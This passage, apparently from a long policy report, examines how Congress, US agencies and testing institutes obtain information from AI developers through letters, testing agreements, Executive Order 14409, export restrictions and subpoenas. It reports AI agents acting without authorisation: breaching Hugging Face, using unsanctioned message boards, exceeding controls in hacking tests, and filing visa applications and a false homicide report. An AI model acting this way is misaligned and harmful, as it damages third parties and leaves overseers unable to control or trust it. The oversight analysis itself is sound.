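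This may help explain why neither company gave Casar a count of its models' unauthorised acts. A lawyer would have had good reason to advise against stating a total, because any number could turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic's July total did. Casar's response still referred to three incidents, and it is unclear whether Anthropic knew about the fourth when it wrote to him.

### Other voluntary requests in 2026

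Companies were talking to Congress before anyone knew of the incidents. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. They discussed the hacking abilities of their new models, the danger to critical infrastructure, and a White House accusation that Chinese groups were copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff.

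Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chairman, said these meetings helped ensure "Congress is asking the right questions". The meetings gave staff access to people who understood the models, and were probably little burden to the companies, which were describing products they wanted the government to use. The public account does not show whether either company volunteered bad news.

Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking member, requested a briefing after the Hugging Face incident. Their letter of 31 July, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), had no numbered questions and no deadline. They said they wanted to understand the limits of security guardrails and how companies could better secure their testing environments. The chairman's signature gave the letter more weight than Casar's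 letter had, but outsiders had no list of questions to judge the answer against. There seems to be no public account of the briefing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chairman's support helped.

Senator Blumenthal's seven questions to OpenAI drew on evidence from outside researchers, who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that the company had known by June and had taken steps to cut off access. In questions published by his office, the senator asked when OpenAI had learned of this and why it had not disclosed it. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

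OpenAI could not easily have answered these questions by pointing to its report on the Hugging Face incident. Blumenthal could also check an answer against the researchers' account, which would conflict with a claim that OpenAI learned of the website in August. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

House Democratic committee leaders have since tried to get information before it appears in the press. The National Law Review reports that they asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about misalignment and safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. It does not name the companies or say whether any agreed. If they did, members would not have to know about an incident before they could ask about it. But the deadline runs from detection. Anthropic's April incident went undetected for about three months, so the company could have met the deadline and still not told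 Congress until July. Each company would also decide what counts as an incident, unless the leaders supplied a definition.

### Which requests got substance

The replies to Casar are the best evidence available, and there are only two of them. Both companies said more about the known incidents than about anything that would have required a new search or a promise. Neither gave a count of unauthorised acts or guaranteed that nothing similar would happen again. This fits the legal incentives and the work involved, since describing an incident again is much easier than searching a year of records.

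Not everything the companies then disclosed can be credited to the letters. OpenAI published its technical report two days after the members' deadline, but it had its own reasons to publish and had already commissioned an outside review. Anthropic had promised further investigation in July. The letters may have made the disclosures faster or fuller, but there is no way to know what the companies would have published without them.

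California claims that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state's investigators, who had subpoena power. Casar's question 13 had asked for much the same number and got no answer. This is the clearest comparison between asking and compelling. If the claim is true, OpenAI could produce such a figure for the investigators, though it also had more time to compile one.

The closed briefings are the largest gap in the evidence. Companies may have told committee staff far more in private than they told Casar, or they may have repeated what was already in their blog posts. Committees could make it easier to judge which happened by keeping a dated list of the questions they asked and the ones the company declined, even if the answers had to stay secret.

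## Voluntary access for executive agencies and testing institutes

While members of Congress were asking OpenAI and Anthropic to describe their models, government testers in the United States and Britain were running such models themselves with the developers' permission. Under these agreements, officials can get evidence that they could not get from a reply to a letter. How much they see depends on the terms and on how free the developer is to refuse. The events of June 2026 raised doubts about whether developers are free to refuse.

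### The terms of access

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. Each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute would receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had already renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

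An official negotiating a similar agreement has to decide which models to cover. The phrase "major new models" leaves out minor updates, and a company could argue that it also leaves out models used only internally. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to NIST, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased.

Testers who get a model before release can report problems while they are still easy to fix. But the developer may keep changing the model after the tests, so testers also need the public version to check that their results still hold.

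Testers also need access to the model without its safeguards. A model that refuses to write an attack may be unable to write one, or may only have learned to refuse, and testers who have only the public version cannot always tell which. NIST said developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. An agreement should provide for access to both versions, since testers need the safeguards on to judge how well they work.

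The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI did publish some assessments, but *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) said the administration had reportedly told it to stop in June. Federal experts outside CAISI can take part in the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. NIST mentioned no similar arrangement for legislators or state officials.

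*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could probably stop cooperating without a penalty. An agency that relies on voluntary access could at least ask for written notice before access ends and for the right to announce that it has ended. A developer would find it harder to withdraw if the agency could make the withdrawal public.

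### What testers learned

Developers have also given UK AISI access to models before release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers in the weeks before it launched its Fable 5 model in June. These groups and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to get around the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. This is Anthropic's summary of the results, but the outside testers could contradict it if it were wrong.

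UK AISI saw GPT-5.6 Sol take unsanctioned actions in its tests, which gave House members an example they could cite without relying on OpenAI's own account. But testers see only their own trials, so officials would still need OpenAI's records to learn how often such actions happened inside the company.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, partly to create a regular procedure for testing models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST is only one of the bodies they must consult, although it had announced a month earlier that CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact for testing.

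The procedure starts with a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The NSA director uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer may also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early. The order also calls for rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property to protect what the developer hands over.

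The 30 days come before release to those partners, not to the public, so more than a month could pass between the government first getting access and the public release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the order's terms. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

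The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they finished on time, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates wrote to Trump asking him to release it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

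The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a second-hand account of reporting by Axios, describes leaked details of a framework that keeps models in secure environments during review and exempts open-source models. If this is right, the exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. Officials could also download the weights, but only once they were public.

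Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but this does not justify keeping the whole procedure secret. De Mooy notes that US export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She wants officials to publish which kinds of ability make a model "covered", what happens when the review period runs out, and how they choose the trusted partners. By her count, about 100 organisations had early access in August, and nobody outside the process knew the selection criteria.

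### The June restrictions

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models without the company's consent. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those living in the United States or working for the company. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026),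 a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that this was a minor problem because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but CAISI could have checked it.

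The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule on exports that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considers both a stretch. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and three of its own advisory opinions had held that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. No one had used the military intelligence rule to control access by every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

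Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then it had obtained promises of more information. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick ended the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government and report malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It said it would give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help them, notify them of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them. Some of this continued earlier work, so not all of it resulted from the restrictions.

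OpenAI was also affected. On 26 June, it announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would begin with a limited release at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the release covered around 20 companies, all approved by the government. OpenAI opposed making this kind of process the long-term default but thought complying was the quickest way to a broad release.

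The next day, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised the alert that staff traced to the ExploitGym hacking test. Officials were still discussing when GPT-5.6 could go on general sale, and it is unclear whether OpenAI told them about the alert. Their say over who could use the product did not necessarily let them see what was happening in the company's own tests.

### Is it a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides what standards new models must meet, who may use them early and when companies may release them. In its view, no single step created a licensing system, but together the steps amount to one. OpenAI had formally agreed to delay its release, but it had just seen the government act against Anthropic's model, Mythos. The think tank also worried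 that a president could secretly favour a political ally or a company in which he had invested. It accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wanted Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models. The Center for American Progress called the June restrictions a stark contradiction of this. The restrictions may still be legally consistent with the order, because section 3(c) limits only the review procedure, section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Commerce was relying on a different law.

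Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, defended the restrictions before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI is the part of the department that makes such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI was worried about a narrow weakness in a strong system, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing its assessment.

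Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary procedure. This is the best evidence for the accusation that the procedure amounts to licensing, because an official responsible for export controls linked those powers to companies refusing to take part. Lutnick was equally careless when he wrote, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

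The Center for American Progress's claim that the government punishes companies that refuse its requests is less well supported. Anthropic had let US officials test Fable 5 before launch. The administration's complaint, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), was that the company had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Cooperating with testers therefore did not protect the developer, which is a different problem and perhaps a worse one for anybody who wants information. A company that fears a restriction has good reason to allow testing, but it has less reason to volunteer bad news to CAISI when another part of the same department can take its product off the market.

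The law does not require developers to get a licence, but in June the two most prominent developers could not release their newest models widely without the government's approval. A formal licensing system would at least have published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal.

### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

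Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to make sure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor would each check that the monitoring works and report to a committee of the company's board. None of the promises quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* gives an official a right to information. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is also no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

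The accord could still help officials indirectly. If the companies keep their promises, each will have audit reports and committee papers that record which safeguards failed and who knew. An official with compulsory powers could demand these documents by name. An official without them could ask a company whether it has hired an auditor, who the auditor is, and when the committee last received a report. A company that has made these promises publicly would find it awkward to refuse.

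### Where voluntary access fails

The July incidents are a useful test of these arrangements because OpenAI's agents acted on their own during the company's evaluations, without anyone misusing a product. The table applies each arrangement's published terms to those events, even where the terms came later.

| Arrangement | What officials receive | Would they have learned of the July incidents? |
|---|---|---|
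| CAISI agreements | Major new models, before and after release | Only if similar behaviour appeared in their own tests; NIST announced no duty to report incidents |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to covered models for up to 30 days before release to partners | Probably not; the order offers access to models, not to logs, and a model with no planned release has no review date |
| Anthropic's June commitments, had OpenAI made them | Early access, significant jailbreaks, patterns of misuse, threat reports | Unclear; the commitments focus on people misusing models |
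| White House accord | Nothing directly | No; the company's board would receive the reports |

The largest gap is in the treatment of unreleased models, such as the one that took part in the Hugging Face attack. A developer can ask the government to assess a model that is still in development, but the order's review period is tied to a release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before the review period applied. The order also focuses on hacking and leaves out other dangers. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not count as "covered" unless it was also good at hacking.

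Access can also end suddenly. The Congressional Research Service warned that the order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Some bills in Congress would make testing mandatory. Commerce can conduct compulsory surveys under the Defense Production Act, but these would not let anyone run the model. A future president could also rescind the order, as Trump did with President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

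A developer's consent is not always enough. The June restrictions applied to all foreign nationals, apparently including UK AISI's staff, so a company apparently needed a licence to show its most powerful models to an allied government's testers. Testing institutes outside the United States should ask for an exemption from such controls in advance.

Congress has struggled to find out what the agencies are doing. On 3 August, Senator Gillibrand and four other senators sent the administration a letter complaining about decisions made out of public view (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They said that an executive using powers delegated by Congress must keep Congress fully informed. They asked which officials assess the models, what standards those officials apply and how a company can challenge a decision. They asked for a reply within 30 days, with any secret material in a classified annex,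 which was sensible because it left the administration little excuse for withholding the rest. The framework was still unpublished about a week after the senators' deadline.

In one of their nine questions, the senators asked how the administration records model changes it has requested informally, including when it has raised the prospect of export controls. The question deserves more attention than it got. If an official asks for a change by telephone and the company agrees, there may be no record to subpoena, whereas a written agreement with CAISI at least leaves a document that Congress can ask for.

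## Subpoenas from the US Congress

A congressional committee can order a private company to hand over documents or send a witness without having to show that the company broke a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) deals mainly with federal agencies but notes that its lessons generally apply to private companies too. Committees seldom use this power fully. Their rules might not let a chair issue a subpoena alone, and only the full House or Senate can punish a company for ignoring one.

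### The constitutional basis

The Constitution does not explicitly give Congress the power to issue subpoenas. The Supreme Court inferred that power in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), after the Senate ordered the arrest of a bank president who had ignored its subpoenas in an investigation of his brother, a former attorney general. The Court reasoned that Congress cannot legislate well without information and that people often will not volunteer it, so the power to make laws includes a power to compel answers. Because the subpoena power derives from the power to make laws, a committee needs a valid legislative purpose, meaning its inquiry must concern something Congress could pass a law about.

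In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a union organiser who had refused to tell a House committee which of his former associates had been Communists. It held that Congress may not expose people's private affairs just for the sake of exposure. It also held that a witness who could go to prison for refusing to answer must be able to tell how the question relates to the inquiry. A careful committee therefore defines its subject in writing before it sends a subpoena.

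*Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) made congressional subpoenas much harder to challenge in advance. A Senate subcommittee had demanded an anti-war group's records from its bank, and the Supreme Court refused to let the group sue the senators to stop it. The Court also said that an inquiry can be legitimate even if it produces no result, and that judges should not examine the members' motives. A developer that objects to a subpoena therefore usually has to refuse to comply and make its argument when Congress tries to enforce it. Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate* (2025), a law firm's guide to committee powers, found no case in nearly 150 years in which a challenge succeeded because Congress lacked a legislative purpose.

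*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) concerned House subpoenas to President Trump's accountants and banks. The Supreme Court required judges to scrutinize demands for a president's personal papers more closely, considering whether Congress could get the information elsewhere and whether it had asked for more than it needed. That stricter test would not normally apply to an AI developer's logs. But the Court repeated that Congress may not use subpoenas to enforce the law, which is the job of prosecutors and courts. Senator Blumenthal's office raised the possibility of a federal crime in its September letter. If a committee followed up with a subpoena, it could defend the demand more easily if it was asking whether the law needs changing than if it was trying to prove that OpenAI broke it.

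Judges are more willing to intervene early when a committee subpoenas one party for records that concern another. Gibson Dunn notes that the party the records concern can then ask a court to stop the recipient from complying. If a committee subpoenaed Irregular, the contractor that ran Anthropic's tests, Anthropic could try to block the subpoena. A subpoena sent directly to a developer is less likely to reach court early on.

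OpenAI would struggle to argue that Congress has no legislative purpose in asking about its agents. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 9 September the company was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules, including a duty to give written notice when a model gets around security controls.

### Which chairs can act alone

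Every standing committee can issue subpoenas, but each sets its own procedure. Most House committee chairs can issue one without a vote. Most Senate chairs need either the ranking member's consent or a majority vote of the committee, so if the minority opposes a subpoena, one reluctant senator in the majority can block it.

The table gives the rules that Gibson Dunn found in May 2025 for committees likely to question AI developers.

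| Committee | Who can issue a subpoena | Subcommittees |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce; Homeland Security; Science, Space, and Technology | Typically the chair alone | Limited power or none |
| House Judiciary; Oversight; Foreign Affairs | Typically the chair alone | Can issue subpoenas, normally by majority vote |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | The chair alone | Have subpoena power; the chair of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can act alone |
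| Senate Banking | The chair, with the ranking member's consent or a committee vote | Have subpoena power |
| Senate Commerce; Judiciary | The chair, with the ranking member's consent or a committee vote | None |

These differences affect how seriously a company should take a letter. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. If OpenAI had declined, the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, would probably have had to ask the full committee's chairman for a subpoena.

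Press releases and news reports often call any stern letter a "demand", which blurs the difference between a request and a subpoena. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025) announced document requests to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Snap and Character.AI after parents testified about children who had died by suicide. Hawley sent the requests as chair of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, which had no subpoena power of its own.

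Reports also differ on whether the House Judiciary Committee sent AI companies letters or subpoenas in March 2025. Its chairman, Jim Jordan, appears to have sent letters, asking 16 technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for their communications with the Biden administration about limiting what AI systems say. The confusion probably arose because Jordan had subpoenaed several of the same companies a few weeks earlier, in a related investigation of online censorship. The Congressional Research Service manual includes a sample subpoena and a sample oversight letter, which readers can use to tell the two apart.

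### What the minority can force

Members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas, but they can force a vote on one. *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) lists motions to subpoena witnesses and documents among the minority's rights under House and Senate rules. The majority can usually defeat such a motion, but its members must vote on the record. Occasionally some of them support it, as happened in July 2025 when Democrats on a House Oversight subcommittee moved to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Three Republicans joined them, the motion passed eight to two, and the committee's Republican chairman issued the subpoena in August.

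A minority that wants an AI developer's logs could try the same thing. It would need a committee meeting at which members may offer the motion, and one or two majority members worried enough about AI to break with their chair. Rapallo also covers the minority's right to invite witnesses to hearings, but a chief executive can decline.

Under section 2954 of title 5 of the US Code, seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five members of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, can request information from an executive agency without the majority's agreement. Congress passed the original version in 1928, when it abolished many routine agency reports and wanted some members to be able to get the same information on request. The law applies only to executive agencies, so OpenAI has no duty under it.

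Members could still use it to find out what a developer had told the government. They might ask the Commerce Department for CAISI's assessment of Fable 5, or for any record of officials asking a company to change a model. It is unclear what they could do if the department refused. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that members could sue, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case.

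Minority members can also ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, to examine AI products itself. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, requested an audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators posing as ordinary users got past each product's safeguards in less than 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. Anthropic objected that there were too few trials for statistical significance, and GAO agreed. The investigators did not need the companies' permission, but their method works only for products that the public can use, so it would not have revealed what OpenAI's unreleased model did in July.

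### From letter to contempt

Committees usually start with a letter and may then ask for an interview. According to Gibson Dunn, interviews are voluntary and not usually under oath, though a false answer can still be a felony. In a deposition, the witness testifies under oath, and a committee can compel attendance.

If the company does not cooperate, the committee can send a subpoena with a deadline. This normally starts a negotiation. The company might offer the most important documents first, or agree with committee staff on whose emails to search. It may also claim that some documents are privileged, although committees do not consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege. *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says committees and companies prefer to compromise because subpoenas are hard to enforce.

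If the talks fail, the committee can vote to recommend contempt, but the full House or Senate has to approve it. A chair who signed the subpoena alone therefore needs a majority of the chamber to enforce it. The chamber can enforce a subpoena in three ways.

| Route | How it works | Record of use | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal referral | The chamber sends the case to a federal prosecutor; a conviction can bring up to a year in prison | Rare; the Justice Department often declines to prosecute | Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser: ten months from subpoena to conviction, nearly three years to prison |
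| Civil suit | A court orders the recipient to comply | A statute lets the Senate sue private parties; the House has no such statute | Backpage, a website: ten months from subpoena to court order |
| Inherent contempt | The chamber holds its own trial and can detain the offender | Neither chamber has used it since 1935 | No modern case |

Criminal contempt is better at punishing people than at getting information. Bannon never testified to the House committee that had subpoenaed him. The threat of prosecution may persuade other witnesses to cooperate, but its strength depends on who runs the Justice Department. If Democrats control Congress from January 2027, they would have to rely on the Trump administration to prosecute an AI executive. In September 2024 the Senate unanimously held Ralph de la Torre, the head of a bankrupt hospital company, in contempt, two months after a committee voted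 to subpoena him. Gibson Dunn describes this as the Senate's first criminal contempt finding since 1971.

A Senate civil suit is the best route for a committee that wants documents. In October 2015, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising site, asking how it screened adverts for sex trafficking. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue, and in August 2016 a judge ordered the chief executive to comply. The subcommittee obtained internal documents and published its findings in January 2017. Officials want similar material from AI developers, such as internal policies and staff emails. However, the Backpage process took 15 months, and a developer may have retired the model under investigation by the time a similar process ends.

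The House's authority to sue to enforce its subpoenas is less certain. Judges have let it sue after it passed a resolution authorizing the suit, but an appeals court panel ruled in 2020 that it could not do so without a statute. The full court set that ruling aside to rehear the case, but the parties then settled, so the question remains open in Washington's federal courts.

### Hawley's investigation of OpenAI

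Hawley opened his investigation as chair of the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he asked 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident and requested documents by 1 October, including internal communications and material on why OpenAI's leaders acted as they did. He complained that the company had given the outside reviewers too little information. According to Axios, he also said OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its own report.

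Hawley was right to ask for internal communications, because OpenAI had already published a detailed timeline but said much less about who made the decisions. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, and the company restarted its hacking evaluations on 8 July. The Next Web suggested the most useful remaining questions, which were who authorised the restart and whether anyone passed on what the team had seen.

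Hawley's subcommittee could have compelled an answer, because Senate Homeland Security is one of only three Senate committees that give subcommittees subpoena power. According to Gibson Dunn, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations is the only subcommittee whose chair can issue subpoenas alone, so Hawley would have needed his ranking member's consent or a majority vote. The full committee's chairman could also have issued the subpoena himself.

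Democratic support probably would not have been difficult to get. Blumenthal had sent OpenAI his own questions at about the same time. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen had asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Van Hollen's request directed technical material to people who could interpret it, but he could not enforce it.

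OpenAI responded to both men's inquiries with a press statement saying it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. By early December, neither Hawley nor OpenAI appeared to have published answers to the 16 questions, and there was no public sign of a subpoena. OpenAI may have handed over documents privately, since a committee does not have to announce what it receives. If it did not, Hawley had two months to seek a subpoena and seems not to have done so. Outsiders cannot tell whether Hawley's power to seek a subpoena got him more information than Casar received without that power.

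### The change of control in January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expected them to hold at least 54 Senate seats and more than 250 House seats. Robert Garcia, who is due to chair House Oversight, said only "Lawyer up" in his election-night statement. The incoming Democratic chairs can already send letters and preservation requests, but they can't issue subpoenas until their committees organise and adopt rules.

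The table of committee rules may need updating, because many committees revise their rules for each new Congress. In January 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee scheduled a meeting to let its chair issue subpoenas alone, according to Gibson Dunn, but postponed it. A Democratic chair may want to try again to avoid needing a Republican ranking member's consent.

What happens to a request when a Congress ends depends on whether it was a letter or a subpoena, and on which chamber issued it. A letter has no legal force, and it matters in the new Congress only if somebody in the majority wants an answer. A House subpoena lapses, because each new House is legally a separate body. After the 2020 election, House Oversight had to reissue its subpoena for Trump's financial records. The Senate treats itself as a continuing body, since only about a third of its seats are up for election at a time. The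 Supreme Court relied on this in *McGrain* when it let the case continue after the Congress that began it had ended. A Senate subpoena therefore has a stronger claim to remain in force, though a new chair who wants to enforce one would be wise to reissue it.

Hawley's letter will probably lapse in practice because he will lose his subcommittee chair. OpenAI will then have little reason to answer him unless a Democrat adopts his questions, which could easily happen. Hassan is due to chair the full Homeland Security Committee and has said that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. If the committee keeps its current rules, she will be able to subpoena OpenAI without anyone else's consent.

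Blumenthal, who is the ranking member of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and chaired it until January 2025, could also gain subpoena power. If he returns to the chair under the current rules, he could sign a subpoena himself for answers to his still unanswered questions about the German website. Casar will still need to persuade a chair, because belonging to the majority does not give a member subpoena power.

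The law firm Morrison Foerster tells clients to assume that anything they give Congress will become public, because committees control their own records and can quote or publish them. The firm also expects committee reports to guide investigations by state attorneys general. Public release would help officials who lack subpoena power, but it gives developers a reason to resist handing over raw logs unless the committee agrees to read them in confidence.

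### Committees competing for one witness

Several committees may want to question the same person, and somebody has to decide which of them take part. House Republicans faced this problem when they investigated how Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China despite US export controls. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists three committees that were originally due to interview Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, on 1 December: Intelligence, Foreign Affairs and the select committee on China.

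Republicans then removed the House Intelligence Committee from the hearing with Jensen Huang. Jim Himes, the committee's ranking member, had wanted to attend. He and other Democrats said their party had no part in the decision, according to *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* (Solender and Curi, 2026). Himes blamed the committee's Republican chairman, Rick Crawford. Republicans said the change would "allow for the best use of the limited time" with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, as quoted in The New Republic's *Republicans Block Key Intelligence Leaders From Jensen Huang Hearing*.

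The interview lasted 12 hours, longer than this suggested, but still left lawmakers frustrated, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

Himes argued, with good reason, that his committee was especially well placed to ask how the chips had reached China because it receives regular intelligence briefings. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the China committee, wanted to know whether Huang was aware that a businessman was building data centres at the Chinese government's request. Members who had seen intelligence on the businessman would have been better able to judge the answer. Republicans could have admitted one member of each party from the Intelligence Committee, which would have added little time. Himes has said that his committee will pursue the matter next year, so Huang may have to answer the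 same questions again.

AI developers could face similar disputes in 2027. Solender and Curi report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, is creating a House Select Committee on AI, and that existing committees may be reluctant to give up power to it. The House could prevent some of the conflict by stating, in the resolution that sets up the committee, whether the committee can issue subpoenas and which other committees may read what it obtains. Without such terms, OpenAI could receive overlapping demands from the select committee, Energy and Commerce, Homeland Security and Oversight, each with a different deadline and definition of an incident.

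## Compulsory demands by US federal agencies

A congressional committee can investigate anything Congress could pass a law about, but a federal agency can compel only the information its statutes cover. The Trump administration faced this limit in October 2026, after Anthropic told officials that its models had submitted visa applications to the State Department and sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had just created to coordinate AI policy, announced that AI companies must report such incidents immediately. According to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, the announcement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

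About a week later, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, said it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The group's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. Until Congress or an agency creates a new duty, officials must rely on older laws, most of which Congress wrote for other purposes.

### The FTC's two instruments

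The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC therefore needs a link to consumers when one company's AI agents break into another company's servers. It might ask whether the developer's marketing overstated its control over its models, or whether poor security exposed people's personal data.

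The FTC uses a civil investigative demand (CID) to investigate a possible violation. It can send one to anyone it has reason to believe may have relevant information, including those it does not suspect. The commissioners first pass a resolution authorising an investigation, and then any one of them can sign the demands. In November 2023 they passed a ten-year resolution covering AI products and services generally. Unless the Commission has withdrawn it, staff need only one commissioner's signature to send a CID to an AI developer.

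A section 6(b) order can cover a company's organisation, conduct, management and relations with other companies, according to National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders*.

| | CID | Section 6(b) order |
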